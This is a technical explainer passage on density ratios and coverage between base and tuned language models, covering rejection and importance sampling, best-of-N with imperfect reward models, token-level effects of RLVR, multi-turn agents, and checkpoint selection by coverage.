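In the example, the largest ratio is 2,000. Ten thousand base draws contain on average 9,000 As, 999 Bs and one C. The procedure always accepts C, accepts B with probability 0.0015 and accepts A with probability 0.00028. On average that leaves 2.5 As, 1.5 Bs and one C, which matches the tuned policy's proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%. The procedure must reject nearly all the common responses for the single C to make up a fifth of what remains. Each accepted response takes 2,000 draws on average.

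For long texts the largest ratio may be extremely large, so we would cap it at some M. The output is then within about Cov_M of the tuned policy in total variation. To bring Cov_M down to ε, we need a large enough M, and the number of draws is roughly M × log(1/ε). If we know only the KL divergence, the bound from the previous section guarantees that M is large enough once log M reaches 1 + KL/ε. This explains the worst-case rate of about exp(KL/ε) draws that Block and Polyanskiy establish. The exponent is 4 × KL/ε in their theorem and KL/(2ε) in their lower bound, so the rate is only a rough guide to the number of draws needed.

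For some pairs of distributions, the exponential number of draws is unavoidable. Suppose a tuned policy produces one response with probability 0.1, the base model produces it once in 20 million draws, and both otherwise give the same common response. The KL divergence is 1.36 nats, less than the 1.56 nats in the three-response example. A million base draws have a less than 5% chance of including the rare response, so no rule for choosing among them can come within 0.05 of the tuned policy. In the three-response example, fewer than 5,000 draws achieve that accuracy. Block and Polyanskiy use pairs of this kind to prove their lower bound.

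Rejection sampling is also limited in practice because it needs the density ratio of every draw. Anyone who can compute the tuned policy's probabilities already has the tuned model and could sample from it directly. The method is more useful when a formula defines the target before anyone has trained a model for it, as the reward does for the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. The ratio is then exp(r/β)/Z(x), and the constant Z(x) is usually unknown. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, show that about M × log(1/ε) draws are still enough without knowing Z(x) when Cov_M is around ε.

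### Estimating averages and normalising constants

Importance sampling uses base draws to estimate properties of the tuned policy, such as its average reward or how often it fails, by weighting each draw by its density ratio. For a quantity g(y), the estimate is the average of g(y) × π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the draws. It is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off.

The tuned policy produces C with probability 0.2. An estimate of this probability from 2,000 base draws is 0 about 82% of the time, because the sample contains no C, and 1 if C appears once. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about a hundred appearances of C, or a million draws. Estimating the probability of response A with the same relative accuracy takes eleven or twelve draws. The number of draws needed therefore depends on the quantity being estimated as well as on the two models. Block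 and Shetty account for this in their analysis of importance sampling by measuring coverage after weighting the target by g.

| Task, for response C | Base-model draws |
| --- | --- |
| Produce C once | 10,000 on average |
| Produce C with 95% probability | about 30,000 |
| Return C as often as the tuned policy | about 2,231 |
| Imitate the tuned policy exactly | 2,000 per output, on average |
| Estimate C's tuned probability with a 10% standard error | about 1,000,000 |

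Imitating the tuned policy takes fewer draws than producing C once, because only one in five imitated responses has to be C. Estimation takes by far the most draws.

Block and Shetty credit Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, with proving that a number of draws exponential in the KL divergence is both necessary and sufficient. The exponential of the KL divergence is a good guide to the number needed when most log ratios are close to their average. In the three-response example it is only about 5, because the average log ratio is 1.56, even though C's is 7.6.

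The constant Z(x), which physicists call the partition function, is an average of the same sort, the mean of exp(r/β) over base responses. The highest value the penalised objective can reach on a prompt is β × log Z(x), so estimating Z(x) from the base model would show in advance how much the best possible tuning could achieve. In the example, Z is 1.8, and C contributes 0.36 of this. A sample of 1,000 draws misses C about 90% of the time and then gives an estimate of around 1.44, with no sign in the sample that this is too low. If C appears once, the estimate is about 5.

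Block and Shetty determine how many draws such an estimate needs in general. They average Cov_t over thresholds t from 0 to M. Once M is large enough to bring this average down to about ε, roughly M/ε draws are enough to estimate Z to within a relative error of ε. They also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no estimator can do much better.

Imitation needs Cov_M to be small only at a single threshold M, while estimation needs the average coverage over thresholds from 0 to M to be small. Coverage falls as the threshold rises, so this average is at least as large as Cov_M. Estimation therefore needs an M at least as large, plus the extra factor of 1/ε. The gap is wide even when the models are close. If no ratio is above 4, fewer than 20 draws are enough to imitate the target to within 0.01 in total variation, but estimating Z to within 1% can take on the order of 10,000. For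 many classical counting problems, by contrast, sampling and estimation are about equally hard.

### How large the ratios can get

The method that produces a policy can limit its density ratios. Best-of-n can't produce a ratio above n, because it can only return a response that is among its n draws, and the probability of drawing a given response is at most n times its base probability.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each response when no two rewards are equal. If F is the probability that a base draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower, best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. They use this to show that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had given as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, is only an upper bound.

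The counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses. Best-of-n almost always returns the better one when n is large, so the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat one, which is usually a reasonable assumption for long texts. In the three-response example, best-of-10,000 has a divergence of 6.0 nats, while the formula gives 8.2.

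Best-of-n also shows how loose the KL bound on coverage can be. When every response is very improbable, the share of best-of-n outputs with a ratio of at least N is about 1 − N/n. For n = 1,000, Cov_500 is about 0.5 and Cov_1000 is 0, but the KL bound on Cov_1000 is exactly 1, which any probability satisfies.

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. The KL-penalised optimum is π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this form follows from the objective, whichever training algorithm is used. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible ratio of a response's probability under the optimum to its probability under the base model is exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ for β = 0.01.

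A right-or-wrong reward limits the ratios much more tightly. Let p be the base model's probability of a correct response to some prompt. Then Z = p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p, and every correct response has the ratio

exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p),

which is always below 1/p when p is below 1. The reason is that the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, and their total can't exceed 1. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the optimum succeeds 99.6% of the time and the ratio is 99.6. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model's own distribution over correct responses. We could sample from that distribution without any training, by drawing from the base model until the check passes, which takes 1/p draws on average.

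The running example could not come from such a reward if both B and C were correct. The base model would then succeed with probability 0.1, so the optimum could make each response at most 10 times as likely, but C has become 2,000 times as likely.

An actual RLVR run may still end far from this optimum. Several correct responses earn the same reward, so without a KL penalty the objective gives no reason to keep the base model's proportions among them, and a small penalty gives only a weak one. In the earlier example, the base model answers correctly half the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, and the tuned policy always uses one of them. That wording has a ratio of 2,000, whereas the exact optimum would have ratios of at most 2. Settling on one wording adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.001, this increases the penalty by 0.007 units of reward, while always being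 correct increases the expected reward by 0.5.

Sampling can also push training in this direction. Each update reinforces the correct responses that appeared in a small group, which makes them more likely to appear in the next group. A network also shares its parameters across all prompts, so an update for one prompt can change the probabilities of responses to another in ways that don't follow from that other prompt's reward. The exact optimum would make every correct response more likely, but in the F-GRPO experiment described earlier, training with groups of eight made rare correct solutions rarer.

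A density ratio above 1/p is therefore possible in practice, but it doesn't make correct answers harder to find by sampling. The base model still needs 1/p draws on average to produce a correct answer. It would need more only if we required the tuned policy's particular wording.

### When the reward model makes mistakes

The guarantees for best-of-N assume that the score is correct. With a learned reward model, more draws also raise the chance of finding a response that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

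Suppose a base model answers correctly 10% of the time, and a reward model ranks every response correctly except one wrong response, which it scores highest. The base model produces that response with probability 1 in 10,000. Best-of-50 returns a correct answer 99% of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so only 37% of the time, because 63% of sets of 10,000 samples contain the wrong response, which is then selected. A reward model that ranks 99.99% of the base model's output correctly is therefore not accurate enough for a search of this size.

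Huang and colleagues analyse this trade-off. Let η be the reward model's root-mean-square error on base responses, and C the average density ratio over the responses of the policy we hope to match. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most

C/N + η × √N.

The first term shrinks with more draws because a good response is more likely to appear. The second comes from the density ratios, which are at most N. The mean squared error on best-of-N's outputs is therefore at most N × η², and the average error is at most η × √N. With C = 100 and η = 0.001, the two terms are equal at about 2,150 draws, where each is around 0.046. At a million draws the second term reaches 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

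Huang and colleagues also construct cases where best-of-N does get worse in this way. Even with the ideal N, its shortfall can be of order η^(2/3), whereas the best achievable is of order η. Best-of-N comes close to the best achievable rate if the largest density ratio is moderate, but that ratio can be exponentially large for long responses. Choosing N is hard in practice because the point where performance starts to fall depends on the prompt and on errors the user can't see.

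The experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, drew responses from several base models and scored them with an open reward model called OASST. As predicted, best-of-N accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores for the chosen responses stayed high.

Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism to avoid the decline. It gives each draw a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, with λ chosen so that the weights average 1. Rejection sampling then picks a response according to these weights. The weights grow only linearly with the score, so density ratios stay below roughly 1/β however many draws the method uses. Once the sample is large enough, further draws only bring the output closer to the same fixed distribution. In the numerical example above, the guaranteed shortfall drops to about 0.01, again ignoring constants. On GSM8K,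 the method's accuracy levelled off where best-of-N's declined. The user still has to choose β, and the best value depends on C and η, which are usually unknown.

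## Scoring a tuned model's outputs with the base model's probabilities

The guarantees for best-of-N all depend on the coverage profile, so somebody has to measure it. Anyone who holds both the tuned policy and its base model can compute the probability of any text under each, and can estimate Cov_N in four steps:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the prompts of interest, and one response to each from the tuned policy.
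2. Run every prompt and response through both models, and record the log-probability each model gives to each token of the response, including the marker that ends it.
3. At each token, subtract the base model's log-probability from the tuned policy's, and add up the differences. The total is the log density ratio of the response.
4. Count the responses whose total is at least log N, and divide by n.

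*Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) uses this calculation to compare a base model with a variant prepared for deployment. The researchers sampled responses from one model, scored them in one pass through the other, and summed the per-token differences in log-probability. They needed the probability ratio itself, so they took the exponential of each total after clipping it to between −50 and 50 nats. Checking coverage doesn't require the exponential, because we only compare the total with log N, which is 13.8 for N = 1,000,000.

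### Why a few hundred responses are enough

Suppose Cov_N is 0.05 at N = 1,000,000. Then 400 responses from the tuned policy will include about 20 with ratios of a million or more. The base model produces such a response at most once in 20 million draws on average, so collecting 20 would take at least 400 million draws. The method avoids this sampling by calculating the base model's probability for each text directly, which in log form is no harder for a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ than for one of 0.1.

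An estimated share p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.05 and n = 400 this is about 0.011, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07. The formula doesn't depend on N, so for the same share, an estimate of Cov_N is as precise at N = 1 billion as at N = 10.

The standard error formula fails when no response passes the threshold, because it gives zero. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing none in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 3/n. So 400 responses with no ratio above a million give a 95% upper bound on Cov_N of about 0.0075. That bound is useful for a behaviour that appears in 10% of the tuned policy's output, but not for a failure that appears once in a million responses. Lowering the bound below one in a million would take about three million tuned responses.

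These calculations assume one response per prompt. Responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, and in the extreme case either all of them pass the threshold or none do. A sample of 960 responses, 32 for each of 30 prompts, would then be only as informative as 30 responses to different prompts, and the upper bound after seeing no large ratios would be 0.1.

Averaging the same log ratios also estimates the KL divergence, although a few very large totals can make the average unstable. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the variance by replacing each sampled token's log ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position. This replacement can't be applied directly to Cov_N, because whether a response passes the threshold depends on the tokens that were sampled.

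### What spoils the estimate

The first step is to choose which model counts as the base. *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's token log-probabilities after reinforcement learning with those of two earlier versions. The final model was far closer to the version that had been through mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on high-quality text, than to the version from before mid-training. For the same responses, the ratio of tuned to base probability could therefore be modest with the later version as the base and huge with the earlier one.

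The prompt format also affects the ratio. Tuned models usually receive a question inside a template with special markers, while people often give a base model plain text. If we score each model with its own format, the ratio mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format. Scoring both with the tuned model's template isolates the effect of training, but may underrate a base model that would do better with a plainer prompt. Either choice is valid as long as we score the base model with the same prompt we would use to sample from it. The end marker can also change the ratio substantially. If the tuned policy stops after its answer with probability 0.99 and the base model with probability 0.001, that one token contributes a factor of 990.

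Sampling settings also change the distribution. Temperature divides a model's logits by a constant before the softmax, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.975 and 0.025 at temperature 0.6. If a response consists of 500 tokens like the more likely one, sampling it at 0.6 but scoring it at 1 makes its log-probability 40 nats too low.

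Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.7, a base model that gives one token a probability of 0.75 can't produce any other token at that position, even one whose probability was 0.2 before filtering. If the tuned policy chose that other token, the response's ratio is infinite. This is correct for a base model sampled with that filter, and the response counts as exceeding every N. The result doesn't apply to the same model without the filter, so both profiles are worth computing.

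Some log-probabilities may be missing, because many services return them only for the most likely tokens at each position. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a list of the top 200 tokens omitted at least one valid answer letter in 21.4% of examples from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The omitted letters had too little probability to affect that study's confidence scores, but they would matter a lot in a density ratio, where a tiny base probability makes the ratio large. The lowest probability on the base model's list is an upper limit for the missing token's probability, so it gives a lower limit for the ratio.

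Small numerical errors also add up. If two programs compute the same probabilities slightly differently, a consistent gap of 0.005 nats per token becomes 15 nats over 3,000 tokens, enough on its own to produce a ratio above a million. Scoring the same model in both programs reveals the gap, because every ratio should then be 1.

Another check is to score some responses from the base model in the same way. The probability that a base draw has a ratio of K or more can't exceed 1/K, because otherwise the tuned policy's probabilities would sum to more than one. A log ratio of 10 or more should therefore occur at most once in about 22,000 base draws. If several occur among a few hundred, the responses did not come from the distribution used to score them.

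Even when calculated exactly, the base model's probabilities treat two wordings of the same answer as different outputs. Answer-level coverage addresses this problem. Identical text can also count as different outputs if it is split into tokens differently. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports 9,472 places where a tuned model's token replaced the base model's, and in 373 of them the text stayed the same and only its division into tokens changed.

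### How plausible tokens make an unreachable text

Suppose that 240 tokens in a long response each have probability 0.95 after tuning and 0.3 before, and that the models agree on all the others. These values are assumed. Each of the 240 tokens adds log(0.95/0.3), or 1.15 nats, to the log ratio, for a total of about 277 nats. The response is therefore about 10¹²⁰ times as likely under the tuned policy as under the base model, and just twelve such tokens would give a ratio of about a million. No feasible amount of sampling from the base model would produce the full response, even though each of these tokens has a 30% chance under that model.

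The tuned policy would rarely write this exact text either, since 0.95 to the power of 240 is about 1 in 220,000. It typically picks the favoured token at about 228 of the 240 positions and another token at the other 12, where the base model gives the chosen token a higher probability than the tuned policy does. If each position offers only two tokens, the total log ratio still averages about 231 nats. So nearly all of the tuned policy's responses, not just the most likely one, are far too improbable under the base model to reach by sampling.

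### What reinforcement learning does to single tokens

*Sparse but Critical* shows how much base and tuned models differ at individual tokens. Its main experiments compare Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One used SimpleRL, a GRPO-based recipe that keeps updates fairly conservative, and the other used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets probabilities rise faster. The researchers sampled 32 responses per problem from each tuned model on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and compared its next-token predictions with the base model's at every position.

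They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69. They sampled with top-p at 0.7, which can give a token zero probability under one model and leave the KL divergence undefined, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite. On the 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. It tended to be highest near the start of a response, as Wang and colleagues also found for the models they trained, and rose again slightly near the end. The pattern was much the same without the top-p filter.

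At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the tuned model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. In around 30% of cases, it was also the base model's most probable token. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Fine-tuning the same base model on 42,000 outputs from a stronger reasoning model changed many more positions and more often promoted tokens that had been unlikely.

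The training recipe affects how often unlikely tokens gain probability. GRPO and its relatives stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability has risen by a set fraction of its value when the samples were drawn. That fraction is commonly 0.2, and DAPO's "clip-higher" setting raises it to 0.28. If training never went past the limit, lifting a token from 0.01 to 0.5 would take at least 22 rounds of sampling at 0.2 and 16 at 0.28. In a comparison that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B both ways on the same data, the higher limit changed more positions, and a larger share of the tuned model's most likely tokens had very low base probabilities. The largest changes were bigger with the lower limit.

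Small differences at single tokens add up over a whole response. A DAPO response in these experiments has roughly 3,600 tokens, and 17% of that is about 600. If the tuned policy's log-probability exceeded the base model's by an average of 0.1 nats at each of these tokens, the total would be 60 nats, a probability ratio of around 10²⁶. Another 3,000 tokens with nearly identical predictions would add 15 nats if each contributed 0.005.

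The paper also tests whether the few altered tokens matter. In forward cross-sampling, the base model generates the response, but the tuned model supplies the next token wherever the two models' predictions diverge by more than a threshold. Reverse cross-sampling swaps the two models' roles. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The token counts in the AIME 2024 results below exclude positions where both models picked the same token.

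| Main model | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Inserting fewer than 40 of the SimpleRL model's tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy to that of the SimpleRL model, and inserting a similar number of base tokens into the SimpleRL model's responses removed the gain. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of insertions, so no single token was decisive. Replacing tokens at random positions improved accuracy much more slowly. On AIME 2025, inserting 13 tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own accuracy.

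These are strong results about where the improvement lies. The researchers also describe the better lines of reasoning as accessible to the base model, which is true in the sense that it can continue them once given the key tokens. But the procedure uses the tuned model at every step, both to find where to intervene and to choose which token to insert. If each of the 38 inserted tokens had a base probability of 0.3 (again an assumed value), the base model would make the same 38 choices unaided about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

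### Agents that act over many turns

Accumulation matters most for agents, which act, read the result and act again, sometimes dozens of times. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to act as such agents and compared the likelihood of single actions with that of whole trajectories. Their main likelihood experiment used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by entering terminal commands.

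The single-action comparison took trajectories from both models, kept each history fixed, and scored every action under the base model. The tuned model's actions had an average negative log-likelihood of 12.20 nats, against 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The paper describes these values as per-token, but its formula sums over all the tokens of an action. The sum is more plausible, because 10.25 nats per token would mean that the base model typically gave its own tokens a probability of about 1 in 28,000. If the values are sums, the gap of 1.95 nats makes a typical action from the tuned model about seven times less likely under the base model than a typical action from the base model itself.

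The log ratio for a whole trajectory was the sum of the log ratios for everything the model wrote, including its reasoning and actions. The terminal's replies drop out of the ratio because the terminal responds to a given command the same way whichever model typed it. For successful trajectories from the tuned model, the total grew with each turn and reached about 228 nats, a ratio of around 10⁹⁹, compared with about 26 nats for successful trajectories from the base model.

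Trajectory length alone doesn't explain the gap in log ratios. Longer trajectories have more tokens over which a difference can accumulate, so Zhu and colleagues also paired trajectories from the two models on the same task whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The tuned model's log ratios were still higher, by an average of 185.9 nats across 193 pairs on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 nats across 283 pairs on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software tools.

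The 26 nats for the base model's trajectories are somewhat suspect. A sample from the base model should have a log ratio of 26 or more at most once in about 200 billion draws, and selecting the successful samples can't produce such an average unless success is about that rare. The researchers probably didn't sample the trajectories from exactly the distribution they used for scoring. Their evaluations used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, which could explain the mismatch if the scores refer to the unmodified models. Low-temperature sampling favours each model's most likely tokens, and training may have made those tokens even more likely. If the tuned model's trajectories contain an error of similar size, around 200 of the 228 nats remain. The exact number is doubtful, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for sampling to reach these trajectories.

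An average alone doesn't determine the coverage profile. If, for illustration, no log ratio exceeds 500 nats, an average of 228 requires at least 44% of the successful trajectories to have ratios above a million. The individual trajectories' totals would determine the profile, and anyone who has computed the average already has them.

Other experiments in the study suggest that the improvement doesn't come mainly from better single actions. When both models acted from the same state, the tuned one did better in only 46.8% of states on a programming task and 42.8% on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely. In states that followed a deliberately introduced mistake, the figures were 67.3% and 65.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model more reliable at combining plausible actions into a long, successful sequence. The likelihoods fit this explanation, but they would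 also be large if training had only changed the model's style of reasoning, because the totals include every word of that reasoning.

### Other routes to the same result

If we want to know whether the base model would get the same result by any means, the scores give only a partial answer.

These scores can show that the base model can produce a behaviour, because tuned responses with modest ratios of tuned to base probability (π/π₀) set a lower limit on how often the base model shows it. We can also estimate the base model's probability of the behaviour by averaging the inverse ratio, π₀/π, over the tuned sample, counting zero for responses without the behaviour. This works because the tuned probabilities cancel in the average. In the running example, response C makes up a fifth of tuned responses and has an inverse ratio of 1/2,000, so a few dozen tuned responses give an estimate close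 to the true 0.0001.

This estimate can be far too low because the tuned sample contains only the wordings that the tuned policy uses. In the earlier example, the tuned policy uses only one of 1,000 equally likely wordings. Every tuned response then has an inverse ratio of 1/2,000, so the base model's success rate is estimated as 0.0005 when it is actually 0.5. Collecting more tuned responses doesn't help, because the other 999 wordings never appear and nothing in the sample shows that they exist.

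The AIME results show the same gap in a real model. By the rough calculation above, the base model would make SimpleRL's 38 choices about once in 10²⁰ attempts, but 8.2% of its unaided attempts are correct. It must therefore reach the answer by other routes on at least some problems. But a different wording may not work as well. Most of the base tokens that ruined the tuned model's answers in reverse cross-sampling were reasonable choices, often interchangeable to a human reader, yet they led the model into worse reasoning.

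A large ratio between the tuned and base models' probabilities for an output is weak evidence that the base model can't achieve the same result. Even if a trajectory of terminal commands is 10⁹⁹ times as likely after tuning, the base model may still complete the task with different commands, or with the same commands after different reasoning. Measuring how often it succeeds requires running it and counting successes, which takes millions of attempts if the success rate is one in a million.

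## Experiments that control what the base model was trained on

Counting a base model's successes shows how often it solves a task, but not whether its training prepared it for that task. This is hard to find out for a large model because the pretraining text is enormous and often secret. Some researchers therefore train small models on artificial problems, where they know every kind of example the model has seen and can often compute the exact probability of a correct response.

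While a base model is still in training, the natural target for it to cover is the distribution of its training data, π_D. Replacing the tuned policy with π_D in the coverage profile gives Cov_N(π_D‖π₀).

### When a lower loss brings worse coverage

Chen and colleagues built their path-finding tasks from graphs arranged in layers. The prompt lists the graph's edges, a start node and an end node, and the model writes out a path with one node per layer. Some nodes are dead ends, but the model can find a valid path with the local rule of always choosing a next node that has an outgoing edge. For most graphs, however, the training data contains only one of the valid paths, and which one depends on features of the whole graph.

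One experiment used graphs with eight intermediate layers. In two of those layers, the path could go through either an even-numbered or an odd-numbered node, so there were four valid paths. In 90% of the graphs, the correct path took the node whose parity matched the layer's number, and in the other 10% it took the other node. The prompt contained a clue to which rule applied, the parity of a sum over half of the nodes, but it was too hard for the model to learn.

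To see the effect of training in a simplified case, suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart, and gives probability q to the path under the majority rule and 1 − q to the path under the minority rule.

| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence from the data | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Cov_5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The KL divergence is lowest at q = 0.9, where the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the two rules. But the correct path for a minority graph then has a probability of only 0.1, and therefore a density ratio of 10, so the model has become worse at repeated attempts even though it is better at single ones.

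The transformers showed the same pattern. They had already trained on equal numbers of majority and minority graphs, along with graphs whose correct path was random. During 50,000 further updates on the 90/10 mixture, the KL divergence kept falling. Coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well, and then worsened as the model's probability on the minority graphs fell. KL divergence predicted pass@N about as well as coverage did at small N, but not at large N. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was therefore worse for repeated sampling than an earlier one.

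In the experiment with 8, 16 and 24 layers described earlier, the two measures behaved differently because of length instead. If the model guesses evenly among the valid paths, the 5% of graphs it can't learn add 0.14 nats to the average KL divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24, but they can never add more than 0.05 to the coverage profile.

### Why coverage can be easier to learn than the whole distribution

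To explain why a model that only minimises its average loss can end up with good coverage, Chen and colleagues start with a model that has two possible outputs, 0 and 1. Output 1 appears in the data with a small probability p, and training sets the model's probability of 1 to its frequency in a sample of n examples.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the sample contains no 1 about 37% of the time. The model then gives that output a probability of zero, so its KL divergence from the data is infinite. But only one draw in a thousand from the data is a 1, so Cov_N is 0.001 however large N is.

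For any p, with probability 1 − δ, Cov_N is at most around log(1/δ)/n. If n is well above 1/p, the sample almost certainly contains enough 1s to put the model's estimate above p/2, so Cov_N is zero for N above 2. If n is smaller, the model may miss the output, but then p is at most of order 1/n. The missing mass, which is the total probability of outputs that never appeared in the sample, can make the KL divergence infinite, but it adds no more than its own size to the coverage profile.

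A short argument extends the result to any list of K candidate models that includes the true distribution. Take a candidate with Cov_N = c, and let z be its probability for a random training example divided by the true probability. In a share c of cases z is at most 1/N, and z averages at most 1, so the average of √z is at most

c/√N + √(1 − c) ≤ 1 − c(1/2 − 1/√N).

The candidate fits n training examples as well as the true distribution only if the product of its n values of z reaches 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most exp(−nc(1/2 − 1/√N)). Allowing for all K candidates, the one that fits the sample best has, with probability at least 1 − δ and for N above 4,

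Cov_N ≤ log(K/δ) / (n(1/2 − 1/√N)).

For a million candidates, 10,000 examples, N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.004. It doesn't depend on the length of the responses. No such bound holds for the KL divergence, because a single response that the model gives almost no probability can make the divergence arbitrarily large.

This argument is a version of a classical one based on the Hellinger distance, and its bound hardly improves as N grows. Chen and colleagues prove a stronger theorem. Up to constant factors, for N of at least 8 and any ε above zero, the model with the highest likelihood has

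Cov_N ≲ (1/log N) × [log K(ε)/n + ε] + [log K(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n.

Here c is a small fixed constant, and K(α) is the number of models needed so that every candidate is close to at least one of them, meaning their log-probabilities for every response differ by at most α.

The part divided by log N reflects the difficulty of learning the distribution precisely. It shrinks as N grows because the training loss penalizes poorly covered examples. If an example is N times as likely under the true distribution as under the model, the model's log-likelihood on it is log N nats lower than the true distribution's. The larger N is, the fewer such examples a model can have and still fit the data best.

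The rest of the bound accounts for missing mass. It counts two models as different only if their log-probabilities differ by around log N, so the count is much smaller, but it isn't divided by log N. In the two-output example, raising N doesn't reveal an output that the sample lacks. Chen and colleagues construct cases showing that neither part of the bound can be dropped in general.

They also apply the theorem to simplified language models, in which each next-token score is a weighted sum of d fixed features. The bound on coverage grows only logarithmically with the response length H. The KL divergence can grow linearly with H, and in one construction it is at least H/(4n) with probability at least a quarter.

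The theorem assumes that one of the candidates is the true distribution, that the training examples are independent, and that training finds the candidate with the highest likelihood. In practice, these conditions hold only roughly. In the 90/10 experiment, training never found a model that could tell the two kinds of graph apart, and a lower loss then meant worse coverage. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example or batch at a time, may also fall short of the optimum. For the same simplified models, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage after a single pass through the data can get worse in proportion to H with this method, and that rescaling each update by its size removes the problem. The theorem also gives no guarantee for kinds of response that the training data lacks.

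### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and often pick the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. In the simplified calculation above, that rule gives q = 0.9. Picking the checkpoint with the best coverage is harder, because computing the coverage profile requires the true probabilities π_D(y|x), which nobody knows.

Chen and colleagues instead use the probabilities of rival checkpoints. For each pair of checkpoints, they measure the share of held-out examples to which the rival assigns at least N times as much probability as the checkpoint does. A checkpoint's score is the largest such share across all its rivals, and the checkpoint with the lowest score ranks best.

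Suppose the tournament compares the models with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9, and N is 4. On majority graphs, the q = 0.9 model gives the correct path 1.8 times as much probability as the q = 0.5 model does, which is below the threshold. On minority graphs, the q = 0.5 model gives the correct path 5 times as much probability as the q = 0.9 model does, which is above it. The q = 0.5 model therefore scores 0 and the q = 0.9 model scores 0.1, so the tournament picks the q = 0.5 model, which has better coverage. In the graph experiment, the tournament also picked checkpoints with a higher pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

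The method works because, on examples drawn from the data, a rival can assign K times the true probability at most 1/K of the time. The guarantee is somewhat loose. With N = 10,000, one version says that the winner's Cov at a ratio of one million is, up to constants, at most the best candidate's Cov at a ratio of 100, plus 0.01, plus a term that shrinks with the number of held-out examples. Unlike the theorem about training, the guarantee doesn't require any candidate to match the data exactly.

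### Fine-tuning that keeps rare answers within reach

Fine-tuning a real language model can make repeated sampling less effective in much the same way. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama-3-8B base model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. The model learned to give the answer without any reasoning.

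| Passes through the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single-attempt accuracy rose and pass@256 fell with every pass through the data. Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern. Many answers in MATH are short numbers, so some of the success at thousands of attempts probably comes from a wide spread of guesses, and the table is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

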